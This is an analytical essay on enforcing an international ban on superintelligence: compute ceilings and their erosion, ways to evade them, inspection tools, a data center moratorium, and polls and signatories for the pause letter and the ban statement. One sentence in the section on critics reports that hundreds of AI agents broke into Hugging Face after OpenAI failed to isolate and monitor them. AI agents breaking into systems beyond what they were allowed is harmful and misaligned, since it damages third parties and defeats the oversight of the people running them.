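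The chip speed of 989 trillion operations a second matches the figure in the agreement, but it applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers. The same chip works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent of the maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, and this cuts the time to two years. Faster chips would not help an evader much, because the agreement measures clusters in H100-equivalents and would allow fewer of the faster chips in each cluster.

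Somebody would probably notice a secret project that ran for two years. Larger clusters would finish the same work much sooner, so the authorities have to find those first.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50%) | When the authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
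| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the faster assumptions, this timetable leaves almost no slack. A cluster of 1,000 chips missed by the search on day 10 could finish an illegal training run two days later.

The draft's timetable is also inconsistent. One article gives countries 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years. A government could do its best and still be in breach for most of that time. The article's deadlines should follow the appendix's timetable.

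### How a fixed ceiling ages

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate from 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years' time will do the work of

3³ × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), this is slightly more than the compute used for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the resulting model would be much better, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with older methods.

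The threefold improvement is the less certain input. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and the calculation uses the slowest rate. The *International AI Safety Report* gave a lower range of two to six times.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run equals after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until it equals a 10²⁶ FLOP run today |
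|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a world under the agreement, where researchers would have less compute for experiments and much of their work would be illegal. But even in the second row, a model trained within the ceiling could match one from today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs within about four years.

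Better training methods also weaken the limit on chips. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the work of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do that in 67 days instead of five years. To make it take five years again, governments would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 of an H100. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would need to watch anyone with a handful of powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

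### Restricting research to slow the ageing

This is why the agreement restricts research as well as training. Barnett, who helped write it, thinks that governments need some such restriction if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. The restricted topics are:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to train outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
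- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agency would classify each line of work as controlled or prohibited, and inspectors would monitor controlled work. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

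Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea. Their best argument for doing so here is that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factof about 7, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. An agency that expected steady improvement would not have lowered its limit on compute in time.

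The bans on teaching and publishing would face a challenge in American courts. The closest precedent is the rule that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979.

Checking compliance would mean tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. Inspectors would interview them, follow their employment and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Inspectors could also check the code for training runs above 10²² FLOP. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique would be evidence of illegal research. Smaller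 runs would not be checked this way, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI.

Tracking people also stops working once AI systems do the research, as Barnett points out. In August 2025, the draft treated this as a remote concern. It judged that existing models could not obviously speed up progress toward superintelligence, so it let people keep running them. The strongest models of late 2026 do a growing share of AI research, so an agreement signed now would have to include monitoring of what existing models are working on, which is much harder than monitoring training.

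### Who can lower the ceiling

Research controls can slow algorithmic progress but not stop it, so someone has to keep lowering the limits on computing power. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a limit must fall by about 9 percent a month to stay equally strict.

The agency would test models trained legally below the ceiling to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, and propose new limits. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. This is faster than S. 2938, which would require an act of Congress to change its threshold. But if the two governments disagreed, the old ceiling would stay in force and allow more capable models every month as training became more efficient.

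A better rule would lower the ceiling automatically, say by two-thirds each year, unless both governments agreed to stop the reductions. Then a deadlock would leave the restriction as strict as before, and the government that wanted more freedom would have to persuade the other. An automatic rule could lower the ceiling too far if research controls worked well, but that mistake is easier to correct than leaving the ceiling too high, because governments cannot make developers forget how to train a dangerous model.

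### What a ceiling on training misses

The agreement covers work after initial training better than most laws do. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft doesn't say that the compute from successive runs on one model is added together. It should, because otherwise a developer could use a series of legal runs to produce a model that it couldn't legally produce in one.

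Compute used to run a model is a bigger gap, because a limit on training compute doesn't count it. Barnett expects that running models at very large scale might need big clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring, but ordinary use doesn't need them. He notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors therefore have to watch far more places once somebody has trained a dangerous model.

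Destroying the model would not solve this. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and training normally produces many copies. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This gives enforcers a strong reason to set the ceiling before anyone trains a dangerous model.

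Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model gains much of the stronger one's ability without repeating all the work that produced it. The agreement counts operations that adjust a model's own weights, so it probably does not count the computing that the stronger model uses to write examples. Inspectors would see the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and could object, but nobody would check the data for smaller runs. Aguirre's rules for counting compute would close this gap.

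Distillation makes existing models more important, because those already above the ceiling could be used to train new ones. It also gives a country some influence over its rivals. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distill.

Finally, a developer could divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, but nobody could hide data centers of that size. Many small clusters connected by the ordinary internet would be harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, although it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier. To guard against this kind of training,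 the agreement limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed. Rahman recommends backing such limits with chip tracking, financial investigation and protection for whistleblowers.

### What inspectors can do now

Governments can already find very large data centers. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the site's transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

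Tracking new chips also looks practical, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs. Chips already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is 6,250 times the limit for an unmonitored cluster, although smugglers have presumably spread the chips among many buyers.

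Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know how the chips are being used. The agreement's methods include cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. Nuclear inspectors have long used comparable methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and two resident inspectors work at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. This shows that governments and companies will tolerate such inspections, but not that the inspections can detect a disguised training run.

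One promising idea is to slow the connections between chips. Training normally requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), newer training methods weaken this barrier because they need less communication. These methods can reduce one kind of traffic by up to 500 times, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

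The chips could also report where they are or what they are running. In 2024, Aarne and colleagues estimated that a version able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the best estimate was still two to five more years. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that these mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Until they do, the agreement relies on people at the site, and if they cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. Switching them off would be effective, but it would also end the permitted use of existing models there.

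| Task | Already possible | Still to be developed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding data centers** | Sites with tens of thousands of chips | A reliable way to find sites with fewer than about 1,000 |
| **Tracking chips** | Sales records and a small number of manufacturers | Chips that securely report their own location |
| **Checking how chips are used** | Inspectors who confirm that chips are off | Telling training from other work when the owner is trying to cheat |
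| **Removing a dangerous model** | Deleting known copies | Proving that no copies remain |

The procedure for surprise inspections has a weakness that better technology would not fix. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China, the countries most able to cheat, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues count on the fact that both would keep spying on each other. But drafters could remove this veto by denying a vote to the country under suspicion.

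Most of the detailed work on enforcing a low ceiling comes from people at MIRI, who want the ban. They acknowledge gaps in the plan, but skeptics such as Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, have a more basic objection. He argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computers. That is an exaggeration as long as frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips. It will become more accurate as training methods improve, so the plan's controls on research are essential.

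### Limiting data centers instead

Another approach is to limit hardware. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way. He introduced it on March 25, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

The bill counts a site as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. This could cover a fairly small site. The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the powerful server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. A large computing center that does no AI work could meet this test.

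A freeze on hardware would be much easier to enforce than a ceiling on training, because inspectors can see a building site from the road and don't need to know what any chip is calculating. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold future permits, though the bill sets no fine or prison term. A freeze also affects distillation and the running of models, which need chips but aren't covered by a ceiling on training. It also limits the overhang of computing power that builds up during a pause.

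But the freeze would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence in an existing data center. Even a site just below 20 megawatts could hold about 14,000 H100s if cooling and other equipment double the power that each one needs. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than seven months. The largest existing sites are many times bigger. Like a ceiling, the freeze would also become less effective over time, because better methods would let developers train stronger models in the same data centers.

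Before the bill's moratorium could end, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth, and protect electricity bills and the environment. Communities would also need the power to reject a data center. Only the approval condition has much to do with superintelligence, and it might not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it applies to products before release. The bill would also block exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which today probably means every country.

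A moratorium like this is therefore a useful supplement to a ban but a poor way to enforce one by itself. It would hold back hospitals and businesses that need more computing power to run harmless models, while a frontier developer could devote more of its existing chips to training. The draft agreement combines the two more sensibly by limiting training directly, letting monitored chip production continue, and allowing the Executive Council to cap the number of new chips each year if stockpiles become a danger.

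### How low the ceiling must be

The right ceiling depends on how capable a model the government is willing to allow, how fast methods improve, and how long the ceiling might go without revision. If *D* is the largest acceptable run with today's methods, *g* is the yearly improvement in efficiency and *t* is the number of years between revisions, the ceiling should be no higher than

*D* ÷ *g*^*t*

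Suppose a government is willing to allow anything that 10²⁶ FLOP can produce today, but nothing stronger. If training efficiency improves threefold each year and the government revises the ceiling annually, it could set the ceiling at 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it expected to go three years without a revision, it would need a ceiling of 3.7 × 10²⁴, and for five years, 4 × 10²³. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would suit a government that accepts today's largest models but expects about four years without a revision, or a more cautious one that wants to stay well below today's level and revises the ceiling more often.

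Research controls can allow a higher ceiling. If they reduced the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.7 times, the three-year figure would rise from 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A legislature that does not restrict research needs a lower ceiling or more frequent revisions.

A ban that limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP is stricter than the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, which would have allowed new models as large as GPT-4. The agreement's limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute and a sixty-sixth of GPT-5's, which Rahman puts at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would stop companies from training almost any new general assistant or coding model that could compete with existing ones, even one nowhere near superintelligence. It would almost certainly have prohibited training the models that proved mathematical conjectures in autumn 2026.

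Companies would also find it hard to improve their existing models. Recent estimates suggest that post-training takes at least 10 percent of a model's total compute. For a model the size of GPT-5, 10 percent is 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 66 times the agreement's limit. Small corrections would still be legal, but a major effort to make an old model safer might not be. Chip designers would need permission to make AI chips more efficient. A university group with more than 16 H100s, roughly what a well-funded laboratory has, might have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

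Most narrow scientific work could continue. If Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 is right, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a successor could use 50 times as much before needing approval and 5,000 times as much before reaching the ceiling. The agency could exempt larger projects in medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. But either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so a German company could train a harmless medical model above the ceiling only if neither government objected.

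## Who supported the pause and who supports the ban

The call for a superintelligence ban has attracted a much more varied group of supporters than the 2023 call for a pause did, even though a ban enforced with low limits on computing power would stop more work. The obvious explanation is that people who would not halt all frontier training may still oppose building a superintelligence. If that is why they signed, a legislator who needs votes should restrict only superintelligence.

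The lists of signatories fit this explanation fairly well, but the polls support it less. Americans' answers seem to depend more on whether a restriction would end once AI is safe and on which alternative the pollster offers.

### How many people signed

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures on March 29, 2023, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later it had more than 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Some were fake, including entries for Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute then began to verify each new name. By February 23, 2026, it was reporting 33,705 signatures.

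The superintelligence statement gathered signatures much faster. When it launched on October 22, 2025, Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories besides the famous ones, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000. The total was almost 65,000 at the end of the month, according to the Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

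The Future of Life Institute has since published two different signature totals for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list of open letters on the Institute's main site shows 134,015. Neither total is dated, but the list must be from March 24, 2026 or later because it includes a declaration published that day. The list also shows 31,810 signatures for the pause letter, about 1,900 fewer than in February.

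On any of these counts, the statement has at least twice as many signatures as the letter. But this is weak evidence of wider support, because anyone could sign either text online and the statement had the help of celebrities with millions of followers.

### What kinds of people signed

The table compares some of the signatories named in 2023 by Kahn and by Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* with those the Institute announced in October 2025.

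| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers** | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao |
| **Technology and business** | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque, Connor Leahy | Wozniak, Mostaque, Richard Branson, Peng Zhang |
| **Politics, left and center** | Andrew Yang | Susan Rice, Mary Robinson, Rep. Don Beyer |
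| **Politics and media, right** | None named at launch | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| **Religion** | None named at launch | Evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti |
| **Military** | None named at launch | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Arts** | None named at launch | Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |

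The statement's signatories also included seven former members of Congress from both parties and, by the end of October 2025, eight Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Mostaque and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed both the call for a pause and the call for a ban. Musk signed only the call for a pause, and Hinton only the call for a ban. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, was still working at Google in March 2023 and left that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

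No head of a leading American developer signed the 2025 statement, but some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did. DeepMind engineers had also signed the pause letter.

Several of the new signatories gave reasons that fit the narrow-target explanation. Hardin quotes a comment in which Moore wanted developers to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" but not autonomous machines smarter than people. Gordon-Levitt wrote much the same. Such comments are weak evidence, because the organizers chose which ones to publish.

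Mowshowitz is a better example because he declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but signed the one-sentence statement, which he read as leaving ordinary AI development alone. Nate Soares, who wants a far stricter halt that would shut down frontier training altogether, also signed the statement, although he would have worded it differently. The statement's narrow target helps explain why Mowshowitz signed, but for Soares it mattered more that the statement left the details open.

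### Why critics rejected the pause letter

The first footnote of the pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the ethical problems of large language models. Its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

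The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected mainly to the idea that the danger comes from AI becoming too powerful. It said the harms are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It called for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

They also distrusted the organizers. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organization, one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonize space. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter served the Institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

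Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the letter also cites, argued that AI could worsen existential threats like nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. A restriction on the strongest models would not address that danger.

Other critics worried about who would benefit. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to regulate by exaggerating what their products could do. Spinellis complained in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause at GPT-4's level would freeze OpenAI while its competitors, some of whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. Musk's signature strengthened this suspicion, particularly because his foundation had given the Institute about €3.5 million in 2021. Tegmark replied that Musk had no part in drafting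 the letter and that the campaign was "not about one company".

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the pause "a terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping people in education, health care and food. He added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that they should not halt technologies they don't understand.

The 2025 statement deals with some of these objections. Nobody has a superintelligence, so a ban on building one would not preserve any company's lead or give its rivals time to catch up. Musk did not sign the statement. Ng's educational and medical products could continue to improve, at least on the narrower reading. Mitchell had complained to Reuters that "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. The statement defines superintelligence, though a court would struggle with the definition. Ng's objection to governments halting technology applies to a ban as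 much as to a pause.

The statement addresses the ethics researchers' concerns much less than the pause letter did. It is entirely about superintelligence, which does not exist, and the Institute left out the earlier letter's measures on watermarking, auditing and liability. Its context paragraph mentions civil liberties and dignity, but only as things that superintelligence might threaten. Someone who thought the pause letter distracted people from present harms has more reason to think so of the statement.

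The critics' claim that harm from autonomous systems is imaginary has been hard to defend since hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the break-in also supports their view that such harms follow from what companies do, because OpenAI had failed to isolate and monitor its agents. A bill could address both concerns by combining a ban with duties on how companies use existing models, but it would probably lose some of the supporters who signed the statement because it asked for only a ban.

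### The poll behind the statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible".

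Supporters often quote these two numbers side by side, which makes opinion look more lopsided than it was, because the survey also offered options in between. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classifies 16 percent of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI because they would let companies develop it either at full speed or through normal business processes. Another 16 percent were ambiguous. The fairer comparison is therefore 64 percent to 16 percent, which is still four to one.

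Tegmark's claim in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" has the same problem. The 95 percent includes everyone who did not choose the fastest option, even the roughly 11 percent who were content with normal business development.

The pollsters also explained superhuman AI to people before asking about it. They said that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The description was not one-sided, since it also mentioned "enormous benefits". But voters who hear about a bill in the news will rarely get such an introduction.

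The Institute also reports that 64 percent of the same adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This result is less well known, but it is the most useful one for comparing the two proposals, because it shows that the pause was exactly as popular as the ban, even though the pause is the broader restriction. The comparison is imperfect, since the same people answered both questions and both restrictions would end when AI was safe. Still, if many Americans objected to a pause but not to a ban, support for the pause should have been lower.

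Better-informed people may distinguish between a ban and a pause. Bryson Gillette tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do. It found that 72 percent of the highest scorers opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. An immediate pause was the second most popular policy among the lowest scorers but was not in the top three among the highest, who preferred several kinds of regulation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the policy rankings do not show how large the differences in support were.

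### Polls with different wording

Other pollsters have since asked about bans in different ways. *Bernie Sanders just dove head first* (2026) describes a poll that the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, published around the start of 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

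In September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of that month, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

| Poll | Restriction | Alternative offered | Result |
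|---|---|---|---|
| **Bryson Gillette**, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Normal or fastest development | 64% to 16% |
| **Bryson Gillette**, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | None | 64% in favor |
| **Searchlight**, about January 2026 | Ban on further AI research | Regulation | 18% to 62% |
| **Searchlight**, about January 2026 | Ban | Unregulated development | 30% to 34% |
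| **AI Policy Institute**, June 2026 | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
| **AI Policy Institute**, June 2026 | The same temporary ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| **AI Policy Institute**, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | None; agree or disagree | 82% to 8% |
| **Data for Progress**, September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | None | 68% in favor |
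| **Bryson Gillette**, September 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | None | 58% opposed |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Voters' support for the same temporary ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation. The AI Policy Institute found a smaller version of this effect for local data centers. A ban on them drew 57 percent support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38 percent when it was data centers with safeguards. The institute concludes that many people who choose a ban are mainly rejecting the lack of rules. The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar bill is therefore not a reliable forecast of its support against a rival bill that requires safety testing.

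The way a restriction ends may matter nearly as much. When the alternative was no regulation, the ban in Searchlight's poll narrowly lost, while the one in the AI Policy Institute's poll won by 46 points. The AI Policy Institute told voters that its ban would last only until research proved the systems safe, whereas Searchlight asked about banning the research itself. The polls were about five months apart and used different samples, which probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. The superintelligence statement has an "until" clause, which may have won over more people than the word "superintelligence" did.

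Eighty-two percent of voters opposed building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it, including 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans. Only 63 percent of the same voters supported the wider ban, even when the alternative was no regulation. But the 82 percent may be weaker evidence for a narrow target than it looks, because the pollsters compared the wider ban with a competing policy but only asked whether people agreed with a statement about the narrower one. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they don't hear the opposing case.

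Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a random half of the respondents answer a question about pausing frontier training and the other half answer one about banning superintelligence, with the same end condition and the same alternative in both questions. Without one, the polls cannot show how much of the difference in support comes from the policy's target.

Polls show that people prefer slowing AI down to stopping it. This was the main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published in September. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported on a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored careful development and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A voter who favors careful development can support pacing, a pause or a ban.

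### Whether opinion had simply changed

The statement came out two and a half years after the letter, and AI had improved a great deal by then, so a second pause letter might have attracted the same people.

Most Americans already said they wanted AI development to slow down, as the pause letter proposed. In 2023, 49 percent of Americans in the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast, and only 2.5 percent thought it was too slow, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Another poll that year found 72 percent in favor of slowing down and 8 percent in favor of speeding up.

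Comparisons with later polls depend on which poll is used. In May 2026, 71 percent told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*. In September, only half of voters said so in the poll reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*. In October, 64 percent did, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. These polls, taken within five months, differ by about as much as the apparent increase since 2023.

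Questions repeated with the same wording measure change more reliably. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55 percent over the same period, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). About half of that period came after the statement's launch, so the increase can explain only part of the support at launch.

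The earlier trend is mixed. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72 percent wanted more regulation of AI, up 15 points in a year. But Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, so by its measures the public was warming to AI for most of the time between the two texts. The two findings are compatible, since people can like a technology more and still want stricter rules for it. Neither suggests that public confidence collapsed before October 2025.

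The passage of time probably affected prominent people's support more than the public's. Hinton was free to speak, and Bannon and others on the right had become uneasy about AI even as President Trump embraced it. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, several company heads who had signed neither the call for a pause nor the call for a ban were endorsing slower development. The ban's narrower target cannot explain their change, because slowing development restricts every frontier model.

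### A short text with no immediate cost

In May 2023, between the pause letter and the call for a ban, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

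Brevity evidently helps a statement win broad support. A commenter on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* thought a very simple text made it easier to build a broad coalition. The pause letter contained several paragraphs of claims about jobs, propaganda and digital minds, and a reader who rejected any of them had a reason not to sign. The 2025 statement has only one demand and two conditions.

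But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the 2025 statement, which is also a single sentence. In May 2023 they only had to agree that the problem was serious, whereas signing in 2025 would have meant supporting a narrow ban on something their companies were openly trying to build.

Everyone else gave up little by signing. No signatory would have had to stop any work immediately, because nobody was close enough to superintelligence for the ban to apply. In this respect, the statement differed only somewhat from the pause letter. Wozniak and Harari were not training large models in 2023 either, and a pause might have helped the signatories who worked for OpenAI's competitors. The burden would have fallen on a few laboratories, whose leaders signed neither document.

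Recruitment is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Most people who sign open letters do so because the organizers ask them, and the Institute probably approached at least some of the evangelical leaders, pop singers and the retired admiral who signed the statement. It may have succeeded because the text was narrow, or because it tried harder.

The ban's narrower target probably won over people who use or study AI and did not want ordinary development to stop, such as Mowshowitz. A short text, an invitation and the "until" clause may have been enough to persuade signatories who had no strong views on frontier training.

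### From signatures to votes

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He did so in September 2026, more than ten months after the statement, and proposed a pause alongside the ban.

Democrats were wary of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause. In August, Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates about it for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology but noted that Ocasio-Cortez was leading the House bill for a data center moratorium. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data center construction in three states.

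These politicians found it easier to support a freeze on data centers than a halt aimed at advanced AI, even though the freeze restricts far more than frontier AI. This is some evidence against the view that narrow restrictions win more allies. Voters can see a data center and may blame it for their electricity bills, so a restriction with a visible local benefit can appeal to elected politicians more than a precise one.

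The Sanders and Casar bill also lacks the support of some groups that share its aim. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. Casar said others, including people in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

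These refusals show that a sponsor who adds a pause to a ban can lose allies who might have accepted the ban alone. They do not show that the ban itself is unpopular, because the bill combines a permanent ban with a pause and a broad list of precursor capabilities.

Some employees of the AI companies go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, publicly supports the bill. But far more employees, over 1,100, signed the milder July letter on pacing.

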